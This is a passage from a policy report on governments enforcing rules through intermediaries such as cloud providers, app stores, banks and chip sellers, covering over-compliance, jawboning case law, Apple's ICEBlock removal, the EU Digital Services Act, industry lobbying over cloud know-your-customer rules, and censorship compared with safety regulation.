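Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His argument applies well beyond one contract, because voters can remove a government but not the board of a cloud company. If a few companies control a service that everyone needs, each can defeat a law by refusing to carry it out. The Karnataka High Court had a similar concern about foreign companies and said no platform could treat the Indian market as a mere playground, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media can't be left in a state of anarchic freedom*.

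The Pentagon's evidence that Anthropic had a veto included Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If so, a private company could have delayed a military operation by not answering the phone. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or shut the model down, so only the contract enforced the limits. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, which would weaken any veto.

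Defenders of refusal reply that a company that sues is asking a judge whether the government has the power it claims, not overruling anyone. This reply is convincing in the cloud companies' case. They followed the formal designation but not a social media post that the government later admitted had no basis in statute. If they had obeyed the post, officials would have gained a power that Congress never gave them, and the courts might never have examined it.

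The reply is weaker where courts are slow or defer heavily to the government. Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling in California, and the D.C. Circuit let the parallel designation stand during its review. An intermediary that has less money, or cares less about the customer it has to cut off, will probably not wait that long. The reply also doesn't cover intermediaries that withdraw or, like Weibo's censors, quietly fail to carry out orders without asking permission, because judges then have nothing to decide.

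A refusal gives a company more power when the government can't easily find a substitute for it. If one model host declines to remove a nudify model, officials can still press the app stores, the payment firms and the other hosts. If Apple declined to remove an app in a country where its store is the only practical way to get software onto an iPhone, officials would have no other company to ask. App stores and large cloud providers are effective gatekeepers because their markets are concentrated, which also makes their refusals hard to get around.

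## When do intermediaries block too much?

Most companies comply with governments rather than fight them in court. Some over-comply, refusing lawful customers or removing lawful material to be safe. The refusal model predicts this wherever a company is penalized for missing misuse but not for wrongly turning people away. The best measurements come from copyright and banking, where governments have relied on intermediaries for decades.

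### Copyright notices

When a host removes material under the notice-and-takedown procedure in US copyright law, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice asking the host to restore it.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied 108 million removal requests from six months of 2013, nearly all of them for Google to delete links from its search results. For a random sample of 1,826 requests, law students compared each complaint with the material it targeted.

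The reviewers questioned the validity of 28.4% of the requests. About one in 25 clearly targeted the wrong material, which suggests around 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. For example, one request to remove a song by the singer Usher pointed to the film *House of Usher*. One request in 14 raised a question of fair use, which is copying that the law allows for purposes such as criticism.

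A questionable request may still concern real piracy, even if the notice is badly written. But the reviewers probably missed some mistakes, because they gave senders the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where they could no longer examine the material.

Google granted 97.5% of removal requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. If that rate applied to the sample, Google granted at least 91% of the questionable requests, even if every request it rejected was questionable.

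A separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, had more problems. Reviewers questioned 70.2% of them, or 36.8% excluding those from one person who had sent more than half. Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak that people made more mistakes on average than automated systems, but that automation produced too many requests for anyone to review properly.

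The counter-notice was supposed to correct such mistakes, but the researchers found no one using it in either sample. In interviews, hosts called the procedure impractical and said people rarely used it. Hosts also tended to remove material when in doubt, because few wanted to risk the company over a dispute that had little to do with their main business.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped pay for Urban and colleagues' research and received most of the notices. Urban and colleagues disclose both facts, say that the funders had no influence, and warn against applying the results to other services. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which lists similar studies, notes that many of the researchers have an interest in protecting free expression and that much less data exists on hosts that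 leave illegal material up. The 28.4% figure is therefore good evidence that one very large system accepted many doubtful complaints, but it does not show how often a typical host removes lawful material.

### Bank reports and closed accounts

US banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency. A bank that misses money laundering can face large penalties, such as the $1.9 billion HSBC paid in 2012. Nobody fines a bank for reporting too much, and the law protects it from lawsuits by the customers it reports.

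Banks and other financial businesses in the United States filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that European investigators followed up only about 10% of such reports, the same share as in 2006. This suggests that banks produce far more reports than investigators can use, though the other 90% weren't necessarily useless, because a report can help years later and police may lack the staff to pursue good leads.

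Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) explains how higher fines can make banks' reports of suspicious transactions less useful. A bank that fears a fine reports transactions it considers only slightly suspicious, and investigators then struggle to pick out the serious ones. If a bank reported every transaction, its reports would not help the government decide which customers to investigate.

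Banks also protect themselves by closing accounts. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of banks along the US border with Mexico. An estimated 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, and the same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk types of customer because those customers attracted closer official scrutiny. Both estimates have a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

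The GAO survey can't show how many of these customers were lawful, and some of the closures were what the rules intended. Its second figure is stronger evidence of over-compliance, because the banks gave scrutiny as their reason. In 2023 the Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor when banks dropped whole categories of customer. This fits the refusal model, since checking a small money-transfer business can cost more than the bank earns from it.

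### What carries over to AI

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives websites much the same incentives as copyright law gives hosts, but it protects the person who posted the image even less, because it has no counter-notice procedure. A website that misses the Act's 48-hour deadline risks a penalty. If it removes a lawful image in good faith, the Act shields it from liability. A cautious site will therefore remove most of what people report. Removing some lawful images may be acceptable in order to get fake nudes offline quickly, but nobody yet has figures on how many lawful images sites remove.

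The copyright error rates don't carry over to AI models. Complaints about models are harder to judge than complaints about songs, so a model host might remove more lawful material than Google did, or it might ignore complaints that are too vague to create a legal duty. Developers may also object more often than people who lose a search link, because a developer can lose a business.

Banking is a good guide to only some AI rules. A know-your-customer rule for the largest training runs would produce few reports because it would cover few customers. A payment firm or model host required to look for suspicious customers among millions would be in a situation much closer to that of the banks. If the government also gave immunity to companies that reported mere suspicions, as Gadinis and Mangels propose, it should expect a very large number of reports and would need people to read them.

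### Apple removes ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people mark sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents on a map and alerted users nearby. It depended on the same app store as many AI products, though it wasn't an AI product itself.

Apple approved ICEBlock in April 2025. On 30 June CNN profiled its developer, Joshua Aaron, and the next day the app reached the top of the store's charts. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, called the app an obstruction of justice. Apple nevertheless kept it in the store for another three months.

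On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE building in Dallas, and two detainees died. On 2 October Attorney General Pam Bondi publicly demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock. Apple did so that day and had removed several similar apps by the next. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about "safety risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging* (2025).

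Apple gave the developers a different reason, saying they had broken its rule against "objectionable content", which covers defamatory or mean-spirited material about targeted groups. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, argued in a June letter to Apple that this rule had little to do with the apps. According to the letter, Apple's reviewers had already examined them all and asked some developers to make changes. No user had reported a safety concern about agents, and all but one of the developers had appealed without success. Apple had removed the apps before it received any formal request, and it still offered Waze and its own Maps app, which let drivers report the location of police.

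Apple's July reply to Raskin became public in September 2026. In it Timothy Powderly, Apple's head of government affairs, said that information from law enforcement had led Apple to review the apps again. Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026) reports that Apple had concluded that sharing agents' precise locations could provide a "potential roadmap for targeted violence". Sellers's *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (2026) reports that the concerns included some raised by the Trump administration. On 28 September Raskin asked Apple for a complete list of the apps it had removed and for an independent review.

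Apple had some reason to worry about safety. The FBI said the Dallas gunman had researched how to track ICE agents. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) told Apple that he had used ICEBlock, but the FBI didn't say in its account that he had used any tracking app.

The safety explanation doesn't fit Eyes Up, which Apple removed in the same sweep. The app stored videos of ICE operations and didn't show agents' current locations, according to a 404 Media report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration*. It would have been little help to someone looking for an agent to attack. Apple either removed a whole category without checking what each app did or had a reason that it hasn't given.

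Apple also had little to gain by keeping these apps. ICEBlock was free, so it earned Apple no commission, and Bondi's department was suing Apple for allegedly monopolising the smartphone market. There is no public evidence that officials linked the lawsuit to the apps, but a company in that position may take the lawsuit into account even if no one mentions it.

### When does a request become a threat?

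The US First Amendment protects speech from the government, not from private companies. Apple can remove an app for its own reasons. An official can criticise the app and ask Apple to remove it, but can't threaten Apple to make it suppress lawful speech. Three Supreme Court cases explain when a request becomes unlawful coercion and why people whose speech is removed often can't prove that coercion occurred.

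*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and it gave the lists to the police. After an officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the books, the distributor returned unsold copies to publishers. The US Supreme Court noted that people don't lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" and ruled that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, although it had never formally banned a book.

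In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it. The NRA said she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the alleged conduct, if it happened, was unlawful coercion. They considered her wording and tone, her power over the insurers, whether the insurers understood her words as a threat, and whether she had mentioned consequences. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) quotes the ruling's principle that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". But an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

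*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) was about the Biden administration's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the two states and five users who sued had no standing to bring the case. They hadn't shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause future restrictions on their speech. The companies had started restricting such posts before many of their contacts with officials. The court did not decide whether the officials' efforts amounted to coercion.

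Under *Murthy*, a developer whose app is removed has to show that an official caused the removal, and under *Vullo*, that the official used a threat. Both are hard to prove if the official calls the store privately and the store then cites its own rules. Bondi made this easier by announcing her demand and saying that Apple had complied.

The publisher of the app Eyes Up and Kassandra Rosado, who ran a Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago, sued Bondi and Noem in February 2026 over the removal of the app and the group. In April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs would probably win, because the officials had demanded the removals and hinted that Facebook and Apple could face prosecution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary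 Injunction* bars the officials from trying to pressure the companies, formally or informally. In August, Alonso refused to dismiss the case.

The two sides couldn't agree on the wording of the injunction, so Judge Alonso followed *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), in which an appeals court stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing Visa and Mastercard to abandon a website that carried advertisements for sex. The new injunction also binds only officials. Apple isn't a party to the new case, so it can keep Eyes Up out of its store if it says the decision is its own.

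Both parties have used this kind of pressure. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert 2026) points out that President Trump signed an order condemning it on his first day back in office.

For AI, a lot depends on whether the material is lawful. When San Francisco's city attorney threatens app stores over software that makes illegal fake nudes, he is threatening to enforce a statute, which is an ordinary part of his job. If an attorney general threatened the stores over a chatbot's political answers, that would be much closer to the conduct in *Bantam Books*. The First Amendment doesn't help the game developers who lost sales on Steam and itch.io if the pressure came only from private campaigners and payment firms.

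### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can also refuse lawful customers when no official is known to have asked it to. Anthropic, which already refused to serve customers in China, extended this rule on 5 September 2025 to organisations anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve. A design firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company would lose access to Claude, whatever it used Claude for. US law restricted dealings with particular listed organisations, but it did not require an AI company to turn away every customer with a Chinese majority owner.

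Anthropic said such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services. It also said they could use its models to build military applications or to improve competing models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Apple, by contrast, gave up almost nothing by removing ICEBlock and avoided a conflict with the government. Fear of a penalty therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's decision well. Its concern about national security may be sincere, but preventing distillation also protects it from competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

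When Anthropic refuses a lawful customer over its ownership, the effect on that customer is the same as over-compliance, because Anthropic has found nothing wrong with the customer's conduct. Ownership is an attractive test because a company can check it from corporate records, which takes much less work than monitoring how every customer uses a model. The US government's November 2026 rule on computing uses a similar test for the same reason.

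### Reasons, appeals and outside review

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives people several ways to challenge a wrongful removal:

- *Statement of reasons.* A hosting company must tell the affected user what it did, which facts it relied on and which law or rule the user broke. It must also say whether it acted on a complaint, where that is relevant.
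- *Internal complaint.* Users have at least six months to challenge the decision free of charge, and a platform can't leave the answer entirely to software.
- *Outside dispute settlement.* Users can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays its fees if the user wins, but the decision isn't binding.

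These rights depend on what kind of intermediary made the decision:

| Intermediary | Statement of reasons | Internal complaint | Outside settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's or Google's app store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large public model host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model host with fewer than 50 staff and low revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud provider that hosts a customer's private files | Yes | No | No |
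| Card network or payment processor | No | No | No |

The last row shows a serious gap. When a payment firm drops a site like Civitai, the Act doesn't require the firm to explain the decision, which can lead to the removal of thousands of models. If the site then deletes a user's model, it has to give that user a reason, but may know little more than that its payment processor objected. The Act also doesn't give customers a right to a hearing if Anthropic refuses to serve them, because refusing to sell access to a model isn't a decision about something the customer has posted.

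Many appeals succeed. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

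These rates show that appeals can correct many errors when the procedure is free and easy to use. The American counter-notice never corrected errors on that scale. The rates don't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people are more likely to complain when they have a good case. The outside bodies handle only one dispute for tens of thousands of internal complaints. Most of these decisions concern social media posts, which a reviewer can judge in minutes. There are no comparable figures for AI apps or models, which a reviewer might have to test.

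Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the publisher of Eyes Up could have asked an independent body whether a video archive breaks a rule about objectionable content, and Apple would have had to say which facts it relied on. But if a store cites only its own rules and doesn't mention a phone call from a minister, the developer may never find out about it. A formal order under the Act must state its legal basis and explain why the material is illegal, so an official without a good legal case has a reason to make an informal request instead.

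A successful appeal also doesn't automatically repay the sales a developer lost while waiting, and a small developer with one app may run out of money before the 90 days are over. In the refusal model, an appeal raises *w*, the platform's cost for a wrongful refusal, by little more than the cost of handling the complaint. That gives a store some reason to correct its mistakes but not much reason to avoid them.

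## When do intermediaries shape the rules for their own benefit?

Companies that enforce a rule often help to write it, because officials need to know how a cloud service or app store works before they can regulate it. Abbott and colleagues warned that intermediaries can slant their advice towards rules that suit them. This leads to *capture* when the rules or their enforcement come to serve the companies' interests over the public's.

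Useful expertise can look much the same from outside, since few companies recommend a rule that hurts them. Three questions help to separate the two:

1. Did the rule move towards what the company wanted?
2. Did the change work against the rule's public aim?
3. Did the company's influence cause the change?

Suppose a draft rule on cloud computing accidentally covers email, and a cloud company gets the government to correct it. The company saves money and the public loses nothing, so the company has contributed expertise. If the company instead persuades officials to exempt its ten largest customers from a check meant for large customers, that is regulatory capture, because the company benefits and the check misses the customers it was meant to cover. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for evidence of this kind before anyone calls a rule captured.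 It is usually hardest to show that the company caused the change, because governments drop rules for many reasons.

### An industry committee advises the president

The US cloud proposal of January 2024, which would have made providers verify foreign customers and report some AI training, is a good test case because the companies put their arguments in writing. The dispute predates the proposal. In December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives, how to stop foreign hackers from abusing American internet services. It wanted ideas that kept to "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", according to NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). The request therefore already leaned away from mandatory checks.

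Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, and Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom, led the study, according to a meeting summary (NSTAC, 2023). The committee's experts, whose employers would have to pay for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, judged that the checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers, who already disguise themselves as Americans and would have more reason to do so. But the committee acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the options, and some government officials had told it that the checks would make threats easier to monitor.

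Mark Montgomery, who had run a US government commission on cybersecurity, called the report disappointing, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. Amazon replied that Schmidt had acted as a member of a body set up to give the government industry advice, and that the members had approved the recommendations unanimously. This fairly answers any complaint about procedure, because the White House had asked for the industry's view. But the members also included Microsoft, so their unanimous approval doesn't make the advice disinterested.

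### What the companies asked for

The Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments on its proposal (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents major cloud providers, criticized the proposal on legal, cost and privacy grounds (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*). Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order behind it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) spoke mostly for small and medium-sized providers, such as web hosts. BSA (2024), a software association whose members include Microsoft, was the most willing of these groups to accept some checks.

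| Filing | Identity checks | Reports on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Rely mainly on providers' own programmes against abuse | Objected that they would damage trust in American providers |
| Voci, for the Chamber | Drop them, or limit them to certain countries and scale them to the provider's size | Move to a separate rule |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Withdraw them, or define them precisely and add safe harbours | Let providers rely on customers' own statements |
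| BSA | Keep them, but with lighter duties | Cover only runs above a set size, such as 10^26 FLOP, and make customers report |

The proposal already let a provider apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. All four associations preferred this route but complained that the department had set no deadline for its decisions and could revoke an exemption at any time.

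During the campaign, eleven associations cited the NSTAC report in a joint letter to the commerce secretary (CCIA (2024)). Three of them, CCIA, the Chamber and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, then cited it again in their own filings. An official reading all of these would have seen the same conclusion many times, but no evidence beyond what the committee had in 2023.

Two of the largest cloud companies also wrote separately. One of them, Amazon Web Services, argued that the rule would push customers towards foreign providers and their own, less secure machines (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*).

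Microsoft had itself proposed a version of KYC in its May 2023 paper *Governing AI*, which suggested that the operators of AI data centres should know their customers and that the most capable models should run only in licensed data centres. In April 2024, Microsoft asked the government to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Its request fits two explanations. Microsoft may have wanted checks on only a few powerful systems, whereas the government proposed to check every foreign customer, or it may have supported the principle until it saw how much compliance would cost.

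### Which arguments had merit?

The companies were right about the proposal's reach. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, so a rule about foreigners would in practice have covered Americans too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also showed that the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to include blogging platforms. It predicted that the vague wording would lead well-resourced providers to check more people than necessary. Correcting these faults would have helped the public as well as the companies.

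Their claim that identity checks would not stop hackers was partly right. A government hacking team can use a stolen identity or break into an existing customer's account. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, warned that the people the government most wanted to find would be the most likely to evade the checks. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, which is not a trade association, also noted drawbacks in identity checks and called for a workable exemption for providers that fight abuse in other ways.

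But this argument is about people who rent a few servers briefly. A customer spending $160 million on a training run would find it much harder to conceal its identity with a stolen credit card. BSA accepted this distinction. It told the department that KYC could play an important role for the most capable models, but conceded that a threshold would miss powerful smaller ones. CCIA's argument that the checks would be ineffective dealt only with hackers.

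Some requests would have weakened the rule. BSA wanted customers, not providers, to report large training runs, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on what customers told them. They had real reasons, since providers often don't know how a customer trains its model, and BSA thought the reports might break the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what providers can disclose about their customers. But if developers report on themselves, the government loses the independent check that Heim and colleagues wanted providers to supply. A rule could have addressed the providers' concerns and kept an independent check by requiring the developer to describe its model and the provider to confirm only the number of chip-hours.

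BSA also asked the department to drop the duty to close the account of a foreign reseller that showed a lack of good faith in preventing abuse. It argued that providers can't see what happens inside a reseller's business. Yet NSTAC, whose study the associations otherwise relied on, had heard that attackers target resellers because their security may be weaker. Without the duty, a provider could have kept earning money from a reseller it had reason to distrust.

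### Did the lobbying work?

The proposal never became binding, which was close to what the Chamber and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted. The government gave up a new source of information about foreign customers and large training runs. Losing the information about training runs was a real loss, but neither side had measured whether the checks would work against hackers, so the loss there is uncertain.

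The evidence that lobbying caused this outcome is weak. The Biden administration kept KYC in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy despite industry pressure and published the proposal four months after the NSTAC report, so officials were willing to resist the companies at that stage. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 explains why the AI reporting duty went no further, but not why the identity checks stalled, since those rested on his own 2021 order. The department doesn't appear to have given a reason. Industry opposition may have contributed, but so may a change of priorities or the difficulty of fixing a badly drafted rule.

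Cloud companies and chip makers didn't control the rule of November 2026. It took effect before the public could comment, and it disrupted billions of dollars of business. But one part of it favours large American companies, because buyers with an American headquarters can avoid the new licence requirement for countries such as Brazil. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian rival can. The exemption also fits the government's stated worry about local buyers passing chips on to China, and no public evidence shows that the companies asked for it.

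Industry groups are also resisting the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government wider powers over rented computing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that some foreign governments are wary of it too, and that an earlier version passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

Outsiders can read companies' filings, but other parts of this influence are less visible. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about those parts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten worried about companies' influence on academic research. The experts were mostly concerned that capture would produce weak rules or none. Because the interviews record what well-placed people suspect, they can't establish how often companies actually changed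 a policy.

### Who can afford to comply?

Capture can also produce strict rules. A large company may welcome an expensive duty if it can pay and its smaller rivals can't.

The Commerce Department estimated that checking one customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each know-your-customer review and took between 31 and 210 days. For a provider with 10,000 customers, the total would be $390,000 at the department's rate and between $5 million and $45 million at the banks'. The cost for cloud companies is probably well below the banks' range. Fenergo, which ran the survey, sells compliance software and so has an interest in high estimates. Banks may also have to investigate where a client's money comes from, while a web host would mainly have to confirm who the client is. But $39 looks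 low for checking a company with hidden owners.

Fixed compliance costs, such as lawyers, software and a compliance team, hurt small providers most because every provider has to pay them regardless of size. Per-customer costs hurt them less, since a provider with fewer customers has fewer checks to run. Suppose the fixed costs come to $750,000 a year. A host with annual revenue of $5 million would spend 15% of it on compliance, which could easily wipe out its profit. A cloud company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.0015%. Voci made a similar argument when it asked for duties that depend on a provider's size, risk and products.

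Amazon would have gained this advantage over small American hosts, but it opposed the proposal. One likely reason is that its strongest competitors are other giants and it feared losing customers to foreign clouds without the same duty. Microsoft's 2023 suggestion of licensed data centres looks more like a barrier to entry, because an established company could get a licence much more easily than a newcomer. But licensing would also have let the government shut down unsafe operators, so its effect on competition alone doesn't make it regulatory capture.

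Setting the reporting threshold by the size of the training run avoids most of the problem. Few small hosts have the thousands of chips that a large run needs, so most would have nothing to report.

### Cloud companies that own part of the developer

An intermediary can also enforce a rule in its own favor without changing the text. The risk is greatest when it competes with, or owns part of, the company subject to the rule.

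Cloud companies own large stakes in the AI developers they would have to police. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google also owned a share. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that these partnerships had given the cloud companies rights to a share of revenue, some say in the developers' decisions, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

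A stake changes the refusal model. Earlier, an intermediary refused a customer when *qpF* > *m*, where *m* was what it earned from the customer. Suppose it also owns a share *s* of the customer, and that cutting the customer off would reduce the customer's value by *V*. It now refuses only when

*qpF* > *m* + *sV*.

If a customer pays a provider $1 billion, the provider owns 25% of the customer, and cutting it off would destroy $20 billion of its value, refusing service costs the provider $6 billion ($1 billion in lost payments and $5 billion on its stake). A sanction of twice the customer's payments would make a provider without a stake treat large and small accounts alike, but here it comes to only $2 billion, so the provider would keep serving the customer even if it were certain to break the rule. A regulator would have to count the stake when setting the sanction, or make someone else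 responsible for that customer.

Investors also have a reason to be careful, because they would lose their money if a scandal ruined the developer. That reason is strong for accidents that everybody would notice, but much weaker for hard-to-trace harm to strangers or for safety tests that the developer quietly skips.

A provider may also have to check a competitor. Google, for example, develops its own models and rents computing to other developers. If the law made it report a rival's large training runs, its staff would learn when the rival was training and on what scale, and a hostile manager could delay the approval. A government could reduce these risks by requiring the compliance staff to work separately from the AI teams and by letting customers complain to the regulator about delays.

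### Apple, OpenAI and xAI

Apple and Google review chatbot apps that compete with their own AI products. Google makes Gemini, and in December 2024 Apple built OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. Elon Musk's companies xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025. They alleged that Apple's deal with OpenAI shut rival chatbots out of the iPhone's built-in features, and that Apple favoured ChatGPT over xAI's Grok in App Store rankings.

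Apple said that it runs its store fairly and without bias, and OpenAI described the lawsuit as part of a pattern of harassment by Musk. The judge refused to dismiss the case that autumn, which meant only that the claims could proceed. The claim about rankings is harder to support because the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reached the top of the American store's free chart in January 2025, when ChatGPT was already part of the iPhone.

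In January 2026, while xAI was suing Apple for favouring a competitor, three senators asked Apple to remove xAI's products X and Grok from its store over sexualised images. If Apple had agreed, xAI could have presented the removal as further proof of favouritism. Apple left the apps up. Its reasons aren't public, and X's importance for lawful speech is enough to explain the decision. But a store owner with its own AI interests has a motive to be harsh with rivals and, once a rival has sued, a motive to be lenient. Either way, people outside the company can't tell whether it applied the rule on its merits. The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a partial remedy for leniency as well as for wrongful removals, because someone who has reported an app as illegal can contest a store's decision to leave it up, including before an outside dispute body.

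### A chip seller checks its own buyers

Under US export rules, chip sellers are expected to check who is buying, but they earn money from every sale they approve. Outsiders can learn little about these checks, as shown by the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

The Department of Commerce and the Department of Justice published a joint account of the case on 16 November 2026. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

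Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed months after the government became suspicious, and soon after investigators asked for its records. Nvidia may have checked honestly and found nothing, or it may not have looked very hard. Determining which would require knowing what Nvidia asked Megaspeed and how Megaspeed answered. The departments did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing or announce any charges against Megaspeed.

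*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* story that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The story raises the possibility of capture. If it is right and the intervention was the cause, a company would have weakened the enforcement of a rule without changing the rule itself. The official account came a week later. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate information in the press, which they didn't identify, and that the case had moved to prosecutors and was still open. Both versions could be partly true, since Commerce might have stopped its own work while the Justice Department continued.

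The departments also reported that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations, so enforcement in general has not stopped. For Megaspeed, the June 2025 inspection is more informative than Nvidia's screening, because the inspecting agents did not stand to lose a sale.

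## Does the method suit political control better than safety?

Weibo ignored about one government directive in six, and China's censorship system still worked. If cloud providers missed one dangerous training run in six, a safety regulator might have failed completely. This is the simplest reason to think enforcement through intermediaries suits political control better than safety. It is a good reason, but it applies to some safety harms much more than others, and governments have also put much more effort into censorship.

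### Why it may suit censors better

A censor can settle for making material inconvenient to reach. Since July 2024 the Russian authorities have slowed down YouTube, which used to have more than 95 million monthly users in the country, and by October 2024 they had blocked at least 197 VPN services, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked*. People who keep several VPNs on their phones can often still get through. But by some estimates about half the population doesn't know how to use one, and a growing number of people have moved to Russian browsers and social networks. The government can tolerate a determined minority that still reads what it wants, as Roberts's work on friction would predict.

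For safety, how much partial enforcement helps depends on the harm. Each fake nude hurts a particular person, so a store that removes most nudify apps does a lot of good even if some remain. But if a model could help someone build a weapon, one success might kill thousands. Suppose 100 people want to misuse such a model and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If intermediaries stop 90 of them at random, it falls to about 10%. But intermediaries are more likely to stop the least skilled. If the ten who get through each have a 5% chance, and the other 90 each had a 0.5% chance, screening lowers the risk only from 62% to 40%.

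Censors also tolerate a lot of wrongful blocking, whereas a safety regulator that cut off legitimate services while blocking nudify websites would soon have to justify itself to judges and voters. In March 2025 users in many Russian regions lost access to popular foreign and Russian websites. Researchers traced the outage to central blocking of Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up and protects websites, while Roskomnadzor blamed the foreign servers. During a government test of the Russian internet's independence in December 2024, some people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia couldn't order a taxi. The authorities have run at least seven such tests since 2019.

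Censors usually know what they are looking for, because the target has a name or the offending words are visible. In March 2026 Indian officials had X block the satirical account Dr Nimo Yadav, which had posted "Elect a clown, expect a circus" about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They could find that post without testing anything, whereas a regulator worried that a model could help with hacking has to find out what the model can do, and possibly what a customer intends. This makes Kraakman's condition of detection at reasonable cost much harder to meet.

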